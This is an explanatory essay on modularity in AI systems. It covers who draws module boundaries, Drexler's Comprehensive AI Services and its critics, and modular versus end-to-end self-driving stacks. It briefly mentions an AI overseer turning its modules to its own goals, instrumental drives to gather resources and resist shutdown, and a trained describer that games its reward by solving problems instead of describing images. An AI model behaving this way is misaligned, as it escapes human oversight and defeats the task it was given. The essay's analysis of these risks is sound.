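# Modularity in AI systems: who should draw the module boundaries, people or machines

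## What is a module, and who can decide where it ends?

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that work largely independently and that people can understand largely in isolation. Engineers rely on it in software and hardware, and biologists find it in cells and organs. In artificial intelligence, how modular to make a system is an open design question, because the same ability can come from one undivided network or from several components that exchange information. If a system has components, people can decide in advance what each one does, or leave that to training or an automated search.

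Researchers do not agree on what counts as a module. In the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, under "Modularity", the criterion is whether people can understand the parts separately. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, describes a module as a set of elements that connect strongly to one another and weakly to elements elsewhere. According to *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025), a review of networks that repeat one module many times, AI research has no well-defined notion of a neural module. A workable definition of a module is a part of a system that does a recognisable job and depends much more on its own internal workings than on other parts. The module boundary determines which computation belongs to which module, and the interface is the form in which information crosses that boundary.

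### One photograph, two designs

A system that answers questions about photographs might be asked how many people are waiting at a bus stop. A monolithic system is trained and used as a single unit. It takes in the pixels and the question and produces an answer, and its designers have marked no divisions inside it. In *From Pixels to Words*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a model, NEO-ov, which feeds image patches and pieces of the question into one network from the first layer on.

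The same job can also be split among three modules. A detector lists the objects in the picture with their positions, a reasoner works out which of the listed people are close enough to the stop to count, and a writer turns the result into a sentence. The list is the interface between the detector and the reasoner. The boundary between them could easily be elsewhere, since the detector could instead report distances already sorted into "near" and "far".

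Xu and Sankar (2026), in *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder*, built nearly this system for images from a campus robot, with one language model as both reasoner and writer. Detectors find objects and estimate their distance, an ordinary computer program turns the findings into a short text, and the language model answers without ever receiving the image. On 1,328 multiple-choice questions, the divided system got 78.9% right, against 74.6% for an end-to-end model with a language model of the same size. Most of the advantage came from the program sorting distances into exactly the bands that the questions used. When the program gave only a bare list of objects, the divided system did worse than the end-to-end model. In this case, where the boundary was placed mattered more than whether there was one. Even that difference disappeared with enough training. When the researchers trained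 a smaller pair of models on the same 16,000 examples, the two designs scored 84.0% and 84.4%.

### Strong ties inside, weak ties between

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962), an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic account of what makes a division in a system real. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions between its parts are weak, but not negligible, compared with the interactions within them.

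His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the temperature is even within each room but still differs between rooms. After a few days the whole building is at one temperature. The heat flow can be described by a matrix whose entry r<sub>ij</sub> is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries sit in square blocks along the diagonal, and every entry outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε.

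Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends on them only in aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict the building's temperature. In the photograph system, the equivalent would be a reasoner that needs only a summary from the detector, not the millions of numbers behind it. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) applies the same idea directly to neural networks. In a perfectly modular network, the matrix of connection strengths would have the same blocks along its diagonal.

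Simon also had an argument for why such systems are common. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and any unfinished assembly falls to pieces when they are interrupted. One builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, while the other builds each watch in one go. Simon estimated that the second takes about 4,000 times as long per watch if the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added. He did not take the figure seriously as a model of evolution, but his conclusion that stable intermediate parts speed up the making of complex things does not depend on it.

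Near-decomposability lets a person measure module boundaries, but drawing them still involves some choice. How many systems qualify depends on how small ε has to be, and Simon granted that the point at which one stops dividing is "somewhat arbitrary".

### Hiding what is likely to change

Software engineering has a different test. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that each module should hide a design decision that is difficult or likely to change, a principle called information hiding. His example is an indexing program that reads lines of text, produces every "circular shift" of each line (made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end), and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

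The obvious division follows the order of processing: one module for input, one for shifting, one for sorting, one for output, and a controller. All of them read shared tables in memory, so they all depend on how those tables are laid out. Parnas's alternative adds a line-storage module. The other modules call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line nine, and do not depend on how it stores the text. He then considered five changes that a programmer might want.

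| Decision that changes | Modules to rewrite, division by processing steps | Modules to rewrite, division by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into one memory word | All | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifts instead of storing them | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting everything once, in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

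Both programs work, and they may use the same algorithms. Parnas pointed out that they could even be identical once assembled into running code. For him a module is an assignment of responsibility, which is visible to the people who write and maintain the program but which measurements of the running machine may not reveal. Simon treated boundaries as facts about how strongly things interact, whereas Parnas treated them as choices about who needs to know what. Dividing a program Parnas's way makes calls between modules so frequent that a naive version runs slower. His remedy was a tool that merges the modules' code before it runs.

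By this test the detector, reasoner and writer look suspect, because they are the steps of a flowchart, and Parnas warned against dividing a system that way. Whether they pass depends on what the interface reveals. In *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-modal Reasoning*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model describe images in text for a separate language model to reason about. Average accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks rose from 42.0% for the original model to 53.2% for the pair. Part of the gain came from extra training of the describer, but because the text hid the choice of reasoner, the researchers could afterwards swap in a stronger one without retraining anything. The distance bands in Xu and Sankar's system hide much less, since they depend on a guess about which questions will be asked. On questions that needed other distances and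 comparisons, the divided system kept a lead of about four points with the larger language model but had no clear lead with the smaller one.

### What a network is made of

A neural network is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights little by little to reduce the error in the output. Between input and output, the network computes lists of numbers, called vectors, which make up its internal state. End-to-end training adjusts all parts of a system together to improve the final output, instead of training each part on its own target. The usual method, gradient descent, traces the error backwards through every step of the calculation. It can do this easily through vectors but not directly through a sentence or an all-or-nothing choice between modules, so designers who want either need other methods, such as reinforcement learning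 (trial and error with rewards).

Language models work on tokens, which are mostly words or pieces of words. Models that accept images turn patches of the picture into tokens too; in NEO-ov, each square of 32 by 32 pixels becomes one. Attention is the step that lets tokens draw on one another. For each token the network computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The result for token i is a weighted average of values,

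output<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>j</sub>, with w<sub>ij</sub> proportional to exp(q<sub>i</sub>·k<sub>j</sub> / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights w<sub>ij</sub> add up to one. A token therefore takes most from those whose keys match its query. When a model produces text, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same, so the model stores them instead of computing them again. That store is the KV cache. It is also a possible interface, because one model can sometimes take over another's cache directly and skip the words.

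Some networks contain explicit modules and a router that selects which of them handle each input. Salatiello writes a common form as f(x) = Σ<sub>j∈r(x)</sub> α<sub>j</sub> m<sub>j</sub>(x), where r(x) is the set of modules the router selects for input x, and the system adds up their outputs m<sub>j</sub>(x) with weights α<sub>j</sub>. A mixture of experts, a common design for large language models, has many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Specialization is the degree to which a module handles one kind of input or sub-task and not others. A learned router can fail by using a few modules and leaving the rest idle, which researchers call module collapse.

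### Three separate questions

We can ask whether a system has modules, who chose them, and whether people can read what passes between them. Debates about modularity often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three. The last two questions apply only if the system has modules, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other.

In Xu and Sankar's robot system, people drew the boundary, and the interface is readable because plain text crosses it, which a person can understand directly. Most vision-language models also have a boundary that people drew, but their interface is unreadable. In the standard design, as Diao, Wang and colleagues describe it, an image encoder processes the picture and a small network called a projector converts the result for a language model. The language model receives a stream of vectors, which mean nothing to a person who looks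 at them.

A machine can also divide the work in a way that anyone can read. In *Learning to Reason* (2017), people supplied a set of small networks for jobs such as finding and counting, and a learned policy decided which to use for each question and in what order. For a question about how many other things are the same size as a given ball, the policy produces a plan of the form count(relocate(find())). The plan is only part of the interface, because the networks also pass numbers to one another. In a mixture of experts with a learned router, neither the division of work nor the data passed between modules is in a form that people can read.

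Readability has practical uses, and modularity does not guarantee it. *VDebugger* (2024), which presents a system for repairing programs that answer questions about images, traces the wrong answer "bookcase or bed" to an object detector that reported a bed that was not there. Finding that fault from vectors alone would have been a research project. Jackson (2026), in *modularity in software*, shows that common programming patterns that cut dependencies and shrink interfaces can make code much harder to read.

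### From fixed roles to automated search

A human-designed boundary is one that people set in advance by assigning roles, labels or data to each module. A machine-generated boundary comes out of training or automated search, without people saying what each module is for. Many systems mix the two. *Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023) divides a modular network into the modules, the routing and the rule for combining outputs, each of which people can specify by hand or let the network learn.

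Machines decide least when people fix each module's role in advance. The detector, reasoner and writer are one example. *Mono-InternVL-1.5* (2025) describes another, a model that its developers call monolithic but that has one expert for visual input and one for language. A module can still depart from its assigned role during training. Gou and colleagues rewarded their describer whenever the reasoner reached the right answer, and the describer began solving the problems instead of describing the pictures. They had to add a penalty for correct answers that came without a description. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (2025) presents a system that enforces the boundary during use. Its vision module answers simple questions about what is in the image and rejects any that require higher-level inference.

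People can also guide the division into modules by choosing the training data. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a language with no annotated data for grammatical parsing. Developers train one module on Guaraní and another on parsing in other languages, then combine them. *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017) describes a network that needs less guidance. The network learns to write a small program for each question about an image, and it needs only a modest number of labelled example programs to get started.

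Human boundaries can be temporary, too. In *From Pixels to Words*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) split NEO, the forerunner of NEO-ov, into front layers that learn to process images and later layers taken from an existing language model. They froze the language model's original weights at first, then removed the partition later in training and trained the whole model together. A boundary removed during training may still have done much to shape the finished monolithic system.

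A general pressure towards modularity can push a network to divide without specifying where. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small networks on five arithmetic tasks at once, with a penalty on the size of the weights that drives many of them to zero. In the deepest layer they examined, a score for how far each important weight served a single task was 0.88 with a strong penalty and 0.28 without one. Earlier layers stayed largely shared. People had already named the five tasks and given each its own block of outputs, so part of the division was in place before training. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports modular connections from a different penalty, inspired by random noise.

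Free training applies no such pressure, so any structure that appears is a by-product of learning the task and can be hard to see. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied networks trained on eleven cognitive tasks and tried to disable one task while sparing another. In one type of network, switching off individual neurons gave a selectivity score of 0.00, while switching off particular combinations of neurons raised it to 0.47. The researchers picked the pair of tasks and then fitted the combinations to separate them, so the result shows that those two functions can be separated but doesn't establish that the network has one natural set of modules.

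Automated search changes the design as well as the weights. A program proposes an arrangement of parts, tests it, keeps what scores well and tries variations. Salatiello mentions evolutionary algorithms as one way to train routers that make all-or-nothing choices. The same approach can arrange agent workflows, in which several language-model calls have assigned roles and rules for passing messages. People still decide which parts the search may use and what counts as a good score.

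## Should advanced AI be many bounded services or one unified system?

The engineer Eric Drexler made the most detailed case for building advanced AI from modules with known jobs in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He proposed Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), in which general ability belongs to a large and growing collection of systems that each do a limited job. He was arguing against a picture common among people who worried about AI, in which someone builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and it pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to become more capable.

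### Jobs that end

A summary by AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019), also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that "delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". In Drexler's usual example, a translation system could have superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, but its job would still end once it had translated the sentence it was given. It would gain nothing from collecting money or computers, or from stopping people from switching it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that a wide range of goals would give a capable system reasons to do such things. Drexler accepted this for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but replied that people can set nearly all practical work as tasks with a natural end.

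The collection of services counts as general because some of them build others. When no existing service can do a task, a development service trains a new system or combines old ones. That work is also bounded, because finding out what users want, choosing components and checking the result all have a budget and a deadline.

Drexler also separated development from use. A translation program does not need to include the tools used to build it. This separation lets developers use far more data and computing for training than any single job could justify. They can also pool experience, as when a carmaker trains one driving system on the journeys of its whole fleet. The finished product does not change during use, so people can test it before release. AI can still speed up AI research in this scheme, but the improvement is spread over many tools and projects, and no program has to rewrite itself.

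A collection of thousands of services needs some way to send each task to the right one. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as vectors in a shared space, so that a task lands near the services able to do it. A common measure of nearness is the cosine similarity,

sim(t, s) = t·s / (|t| |s|),

which is 1 when the task vector t and the service vector s point the same way, and close to 0 for most unrelated pairs in a space with many dimensions. A broad service covers a large region of the space and a narrow service covers a small one. A task that falls into a gap goes to a development service, which takes longer and costs more. The search itself is cheap. Drexler cited an algorithm that finds the 100 nearest of more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, which the retailer Alibaba used to recommend products. In this design people know what each service is for, but a learned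 router does the matching, and nobody can read the vectors it compares. Even the original proposal left some of the choices to machines.

### Opaque parts in a visible whole

Drexler assumed that the networks inside the services would stay opaque, and he looked for ways to control them at their boundaries. A component cannot pass on information that was missing from everything it received in training and in use, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also give a system an efficient external tool during training. Pressure to save resources then discourages the system from learning the same skill internally, and people can observe each use of the tool. A system that organises food production, for example, has good reason to call on services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to a service for making neurotoxins should set off an alarm.

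This requires that module boundaries stay where people put them and that people know what each service does. It doesn't require people to read the messages between components, although Drexler wanted to keep that option. The argument from missing information has also weakened since 2019, because developers now train general models on an enormous range of human writing that isn't missing much.

His engineering argument, familiar from software, is that people can design, test and upgrade a system more easily when it has distinct parts. He proposed including this practice in interim safety guidelines, and thought it would burden nobody because developers already worked that way.

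### Breadth through division of labour

Drexler expected broad competence to come from many parts because it already does in human organisations. No one can run a chemical company alone, but an organisation of specialists can. Different people can learn organic chemistry, financial management and mechanical engineering in parallel because these subjects depend little on one another. Someone has to coordinate the specialists, but the knowledge this requires overlaps only partly with the chemist's. This is Simon's near-decomposability applied to knowledge. Drexler argued that a single system able to do all of this work would need the same divisions inside it, and that combining the parts into one system would only hide those divisions.

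Drexler responded directly to end-to-end training, which had already produced startling results in games and simulated locomotion. He considered it a good way to make components, but doubted that anyone could train one undivided network to do tasks as different as conversation, driving and research well. He also thought that some skills are better learned outside any one application. For example, a driving system trained only on roads will rarely encounter a child running after a ball, which is common in playgrounds, so it would benefit from a model of human behaviour trained on wider experience.

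Drexler's most striking evidence from machine learning was a mixture-of-experts translation system that Noam Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017. With several thousand experts, the model's capacity could grow up to a thousandfold, and the experts came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. The example supports the division of labour, but the boundaries emerged during training, and Drexler himself called the specialities peculiar. It therefore doesn't show that people should assign the roles, and his critics challenged him on that point.

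### Ngo's reply

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler for several months, replied in January 2019 with *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. He was sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most difficult mental jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that the arrangement would last. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

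Ngo accepted that an AGI might be modular, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or even be able to understand, what each module does and how the modules connect. He wrote that this requirement would be "very uncompetitive" compared with learning the roles and interfaces freely, because "we aren't smart enough to understand how the best cognitive structures or representations work". He pointed out that even on the relatively simple tasks of the time, end-to-end training was beating other approaches and learned representations were beating handmade ones.

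CAIS depends on each service doing a specific job that people know, so Drexler cannot easily drop that requirement. Ngo remarked that without it, we could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would still be unsafe in all the usual ways. But Ngo's objection covers two requirements, human-specified roles and readable interfaces, and one might be much harder to meet than the other.

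He argued that dividing the work would have several drawbacks. One was that many complex tasks don't separate into subtasks. While writing his reply, for example, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on much of his background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He could not see how a service for understanding an idea would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. In Simon's terms, the ties between the two modules would be about as strong as the ties inside them.

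Even when a task can be divided, people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need similar faculties, combining those services into one system should be more efficient. It would be even more efficient if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, since nobody would have to keep retraining it. Ngo thought such a system would be the kind of AGI that people had been worrying about, and no longer a service in Drexler's sense.

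Something also has to combine the services. If developers trained an overseer to combine modules for arbitrary tasks, it would need a broad understanding of the world and superhuman planning, and it would probably have to work over long periods to monitor complex plans. An overseer with its own goals could use every module under it to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, but then they would still disagree about how well a divided system can compete.

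Commercial pressure might also remove people from the arrangement. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on how another carries it out. Narrow systems could then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

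One of Ngo's weaker arguments is that the only general intelligence we know of, our own species, consists of individuals with open-ended goals. He also noted that researchers are biased towards imagining AI in the same form. But evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, while developers mostly select AI systems for useful work. His central objection depends instead on how much performance is lost when people choose the modules' roles or insist on understanding the interfaces between them. In 2019 he supported it with a general trend but no measurement of that loss.

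### Does structure only help at first?

Shah made a similar objection about timing. He thought deep learning had shown that anything people can train end-to-end will work better that way than with a structured approach. This had happened in computer vision and language processing, he wrote, and seemed to be happening in robotics. Structured approaches tend to be available sooner and to need less computing power. He therefore expected services to come first, and a monolithic AGI to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one.

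Two months later Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, published "The Bitter Lesson", an essay that became the standard statement of this view. He argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power, above all search and learning, had beaten methods built on researchers' understanding of the problem. In his examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he said, human knowledge helped at first but later held back progress. He concluded that researchers should build in only methods that let a machine discover structure for itself.

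Sutton's argument counts against module boundaries designed by people, but not against those that machines discover in training, because they are the kind of structure he wanted machines to find. He also generalised from cases where success was easy to score and computing kept getting cheaper. Structure designed by people may keep its advantage longer where nobody can score the result reliably, or where people need to inspect the steps for reasons other than accuracy.

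The blogger Peter McCluskey was more favourable to Drexler. In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), he accepted that modularity normally makes software easier to develop but thought it mattered less for machine learning, where systems often relearn things they could have delegated. Developers still combine learned components with a great deal of ordinary software, where modularity remains valuable. Readable protocols between components help human developers work faster, but McCluskey worried that AI might work faster still by generating systems with protocols that are harder to read.

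He also considered how long people might have to wait. If they had to split "cure cancer" into narrower goals and check each one, a cure might arrive hours or months later than one from an AGI that needed no checking. He expected most people to accept that delay in return for lower risk. He could not think of a realistic case where the delay would push developers strongly towards the unified system, though he found the cancer example close enough to be unsettling. This bears on Ngo's use of "uncompetitive", because a slower design can survive if the people choosing it value something besides speed and nobody else gains a decisive advantage in the meantime.

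McCluskey proposed using self-driving cars to test Drexler's view of modularity. If Drexler was right, a car's driving software should contain more than ten separately trained modules, and if he was wrong, fewer. McCluskey looked for the number and found no clear answer. The count would measure how far engineers still divide the work, but not whether people can read what the modules exchange.

### Why firms don't grow into one

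In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2019) answered the critics with a comparison to business. He wrote that most scholars today don't think unregulated firms would become huge, although Marx and Engels had expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giants. Economists study firm size as a choice to "make or buy". A firm does well to make something itself when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's main decisions, or when a contract with an outside supplier is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

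Hanson saw the same mistake in forecasts of a unified AI. He argued that novice programmers overestimate how easy it is to build large software without structure, and that people who worry about AI were treating that experience as irrelevant. Machine-learning systems had less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but even the best of them had a lot, and much larger systems would need more.

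This is a good answer to anyone who expects a future system without internal structure, but Ngo didn't expect that. When Hanson quoted him, he left out Ngo's remark that an AGI might well be modular, so his reply doesn't address who chooses the modules. The limits on firm size may also come partly from human limits, such as how much a manager can follow and how far owners can trust employees. It's unclear how many of those limits apply to copies of one program.

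The make-or-buy question, whether a firm should make something itself or buy it from a supplier, is more useful as a criterion for choosing between separate services and one system than as a forecast. It favors separate modules where the work needs little coordination and people can state in advance what they want from a supplier. Translation fits that description well, but writing Ngo's essay does not, because he could not have specified in advance what the service that understands should provide to the service that writes.

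### General models arrived first

Drexler published his report about a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early general language model. In it, he wrote that driving skills would be "reliably absent" from a translation system, because efficient training leaves out abilities that the task doesn't need. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. A general language model can now translate, write programs and prove theorems with one set of weights.

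Four years after the report, Matthew Barnett's *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023) identified foundation models as the report's main omission. Barnett read CAIS as implying that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, beginning with the cheapest. Instead, developers train a foundation model once on very broad data, then fine-tune it for particular tasks with a little extra training.

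His argument is about cost. Suppose it takes $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Now suppose that $999 billion of this buys general ability that every task can share, and only $1 billion is specific to the task. If F is the shared part, c the specific part and n the number of tasks, then

separate models cost n(F + c), and one shared model with n adaptations costs F + nc.

The two approaches cost the same for a single task. For a hundred tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion and the shared model about $1.1 trillion. The saving for n tasks is (n − 1)F, which quantifies Ngo's point about shared faculties. Barnett also concluded that automation could come in one large lump, the opposite of Hanson's prediction, and that only a few firms could afford to make the best foundation models.

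Barnett also argued that specialised systems might return because large general models are expensive to run. Once developers have adapted a model to a task, they will want to compress it as much as they can while keeping its performance acceptable. An AI that runs a company might benefit from being as general as possible, but a translator probably would not. The specialised systems would then be derived from a few general models and could inherit the same flaws. For these reasons, Barnett kept much of Drexler's picture, including the expectation of millions of AIs rather than one huge system that acts as a unit.

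### Then the agents multiplied

Drexler has since argued that recent developments support his view. In agent workflows, one model now often plans a job and passes parts of it to other models or to ordinary software. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) gives the example of Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler wrote that generality becomes a specialised role in such systems. The large model interprets the request, keeps track of the context and delegates, while smaller components supply detailed knowledge and do much of the work.

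He also made an argument about training compute that runs against Barnett's. The compute needed to train a model grows roughly with the number of parameters (its weights) multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. The compute needed to train one model of 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models of 50 billion, which together would have ten times as many parameters. It could also train 10,000 models of 5 billion, with a hundred times as many parameters in total.

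Barnett and Drexler make different assumptions about how much tasks overlap. In Barnett's example, tasks share nearly everything, so training a separate model for each repeats most of the work. Specialists have the full advantage Drexler calculated only if they learn different things. If each of the hundred models must learn grammar, arithmetic and common sense before it learns cardiology, much of the extra capacity stores duplicate knowledge. Drexler also acknowledged that specialist models need experts to choose the data and judge the results, and that training one model on everything had proved "unexpectedly powerful". He admitted that in 2019 he had no idea how strong and general language models would become.

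Drexler (2026), in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, went further and wrote that systems with many components had become dominant. In support he quoted Berkeley AI Research, which had made the weaker claim in 2024 that the best results came "increasingly" from such systems. Drexler is also not an impartial judge of his own forecast. Orchestration has spread, but this doesn't decide the dispute because it fits both accounts.

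| Observation | As evidence for services | As evidence for unification |
|---|---|---|
| A general model directs specialised tools | General ability is one role among many | Ngo's overseer exists, and much of the difficult work falls to it |
| Several agents with different roles use the same model | Each agent has a bounded job | Every agent draws on the same faculties |
| Developers fine-tune small models from a large one | Specialists do the daily work more cheaply | One general training run supplied most of the ability |
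| Experts in a language model specialise | Labour divides even inside one network | Training made the division, and all the experts learned together |

Drexler's forecasts have also moved towards Ngo's. In 2025 he expected AI-designed architectures to replace human-designed workflows, and models to exchange vectors instead of text. If both happen, machines will draw many of the boundaries and people won't be able to read many of the interfaces directly. Drexler still maintained that the specialised components would remain comprehensible, with explicit interfaces between them. McCluskey's worry from 2019 applies here, since an AI that designs a system for speed may not keep its protocols clear.

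### Three claims that experiments can test

Much of the disagreement concerns systems that nobody has built. Three of the claims behind it are specific enough to check on existing ones.

1. Learned boundaries outperform human-designed ones. A fair comparison gives both designs the same data and computing, and gives the human side a well-chosen division, because beating a clumsy one proves little. Ngo predicted that human-specified roles would be very uncompetitive. A lead of a point or two that fades with more training would not bear him out, but a lead that widens as systems grow would.

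2. Readable interfaces carry a large cost. The cleanest test keeps the modules and their jobs the same and changes only what passes between them, for example text in one version and vectors in the other. The cost may appear as lost accuracy, or as extra time and money. In Xu and Sankar's robot experiment, the system that passed plain text kept up with its end-to-end rival, but the questions depended mostly on which objects were present and how far away they were. Work that is harder to put into words could give a different result.

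3. Shared faculties favour unification. The comparison is between one general model and a set of specialists with the same total budget, and the budget has to include running the systems as well as training them. The general model should win where the tasks draw on much the same knowledge. Specialists should win where the tasks have little in common, or where people repeat one narrow task so often that running costs outweigh everything else. If the cheapest arrangement turns out to be a general model that developers train once and then cut down into specialists, the claim holds for training and fails for use.

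## What happened when self-driving cars were built both ways?

Self-driving cars are a good test of the dispute because companies have built them both as chains of human-designed modules and as networks trained end-to-end. McCluskey proposed settling it by counting the separately trained modules in a car's software. That count has been falling at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a time when the industry used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turned green. The company calls this "modular spaghetti" and considers it unmaintainable at scale. It now prefers fewer, larger models, though it also rejects a single undivided network.

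### The chain and its object list

The classic design has three stages. Perception finds other road users in the data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers), tracks them and places them on a map of the lanes. Prediction estimates where each will go in the next few seconds, and planning chooses a path for the car. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, observed that most companies used a separate model for each task, which made it easier to divide the work among teams. Debugging is easier too, because engineers can inspect the perception stage's output.

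The perception module usually passes the planner a list of objects, with a position, size, heading and type for each. Suppose a pedestrian, half hidden behind a delivery van parked at the kerb, leans out to look for traffic. The cameras capture only a shoulder and one shoe. The detector puts the chance of a pedestrian at 0.3, but its designers have set it to report only objects with a chance of at least 0.5, so the planner receives a list that includes the van but not the pedestrian.

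The planner needed that 0.3. Let p be the chance that someone is there, h the chance that such a person steps out, C the harm of a collision and c the cost of slowing down. Slowing down is worthwhile whenever

p × h × C > c.

If h is 0.01 and a collision is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down, the car should slow for any p above 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 is fifty times too high for this decision, though it may be sensible for counting pedestrians accurately.

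Training the planner for longer won't help, because a van with a pedestrian behind it and a van with nobody behind it produce the same list, so the planner has to treat them alike. Designers could add the probability that a pedestrian is there, and then the direction in which the pedestrian is leaning. Each addition is another guess about what the planner will need, like the distance bands in Xu and Sankar's robot.

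Mistakes also grow along the chain. If the pedestrian vanishes behind the van for a second and the tracker registers a new person on the other side, the prediction module loses the record of how fast the pedestrian was walking. It may forecast that the pedestrian will stand still, and the planner may then choose a path through the spot the pedestrian is about to reach. Prediction modules are often trained on few such mistakes. According to the supplement to *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), most motion forecasting datasets supply correct, annotated boxes, which a car on the road doesn't have.

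### Named modules, learned messages

Hu and colleagues kept the tasks that people had defined but changed what the modules pass to each other. Their system, UniAD, has modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting motion, forecasting which space will be occupied, and planning. It first turns the camera images into a grid of vectors representing the scene from above. The tracking module gives each road user a query, a vector that collects information from the grid through attention, and passes it to the later modules. The half-hidden pedestrian's vector can include hints of posture and uncertainty that an object list has no field for. The motion and planning modules can also use the grid directly, so they may still have information about a pedestrian whom the tracker misses.

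UniAD's perception modules train together for six passes through the data, and then the whole system trains for twenty. During the second stage, an error in the planned path can change how the tracker represents a pedestrian. People designed the boundaries between the modules, but they can't read what the modules pass to each other. Each module also keeps its own training target, based on labelled data, so engineers can still display the system's boxes, lanes and forecasts.

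The researchers tested it on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded 20-second driving scenes. They measured how far the planned path was from the one the human driver took, and how often a car following the planned path would have hit something.

| Version of the system | Average distance from the driver's path | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning alone, with no other named tasks | 1.131 m | 0.773% |
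| Tracking, mapping and motion forecasting feed the planner | 1.014 m | 0.717% |
| Occupancy forecasting added (full UniAD) | 1.004 m | 0.430% |
| All five tasks as separate outputs of one shared network | 1.154 m | 0.941% |

The version in the last row learned the same five tasks without passing results between them, and it planned worse than the version that learned only to plan. Extra labels alone therefore don't explain UniAD's advantage, and the way people connected the modules seems to have mattered. The experiment did not include a system that learned its own division of labour from the same labels, so it doesn't show whether people chose the best connections.

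Some of the fall in collisions may have a simpler cause, which is a hand-written procedure that adjusts the finished path when UniAD is in use. It balances staying near the network's proposal against keeping away from squares that the occupancy module has marked as taken. In a separate comparison, this step cut the collision rate three seconds ahead from 1.39% to 1.05%, while the distance from the driver's path rose from 1.76 to 1.81 metres. The readable occupancy map was useful because people could write a rule that used it.

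Joint training did not make every module the best at its own job. UniAD's tracking score was 0.359, against 0.378 for a more specialised tracker, and Hu and colleagues accepted this because they wanted perception to serve planning. They also described a case where the tracker missed objects but the planned path was still reasonable. A planner that receives only a list of detected objects could not recover from such a miss, but this is one selected example.

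The larger problem is that many of the test's recorded scenes are so simple that continuing the car's past movement nearly solves them. *EMMA*, a 2024 paper by Waymo researchers, compares several planners on nuScenes, using a different way of averaging the distance. UniAD's average error there is 0.66 metres, while a small network that receives no images and relies on the car's own recent motion gets 0.35. The collision rate also depends on technical choices, such as how fine a grid the evaluators use.

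A recording also can't react if the car does something different from the original driver. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) noted that nobody had shown UniAD working in a closed-loop test, where the simulated surroundings respond to the car. Researchers later ran such tests, and *UniTeD* (2026) lists a driving score of 45.8 and a success rate of 16.4% for UniAD in the Bench2Drive simulator. UniAD's ablations are decent evidence that learned messages between named modules can help, but they reveal little about how well the system drives.

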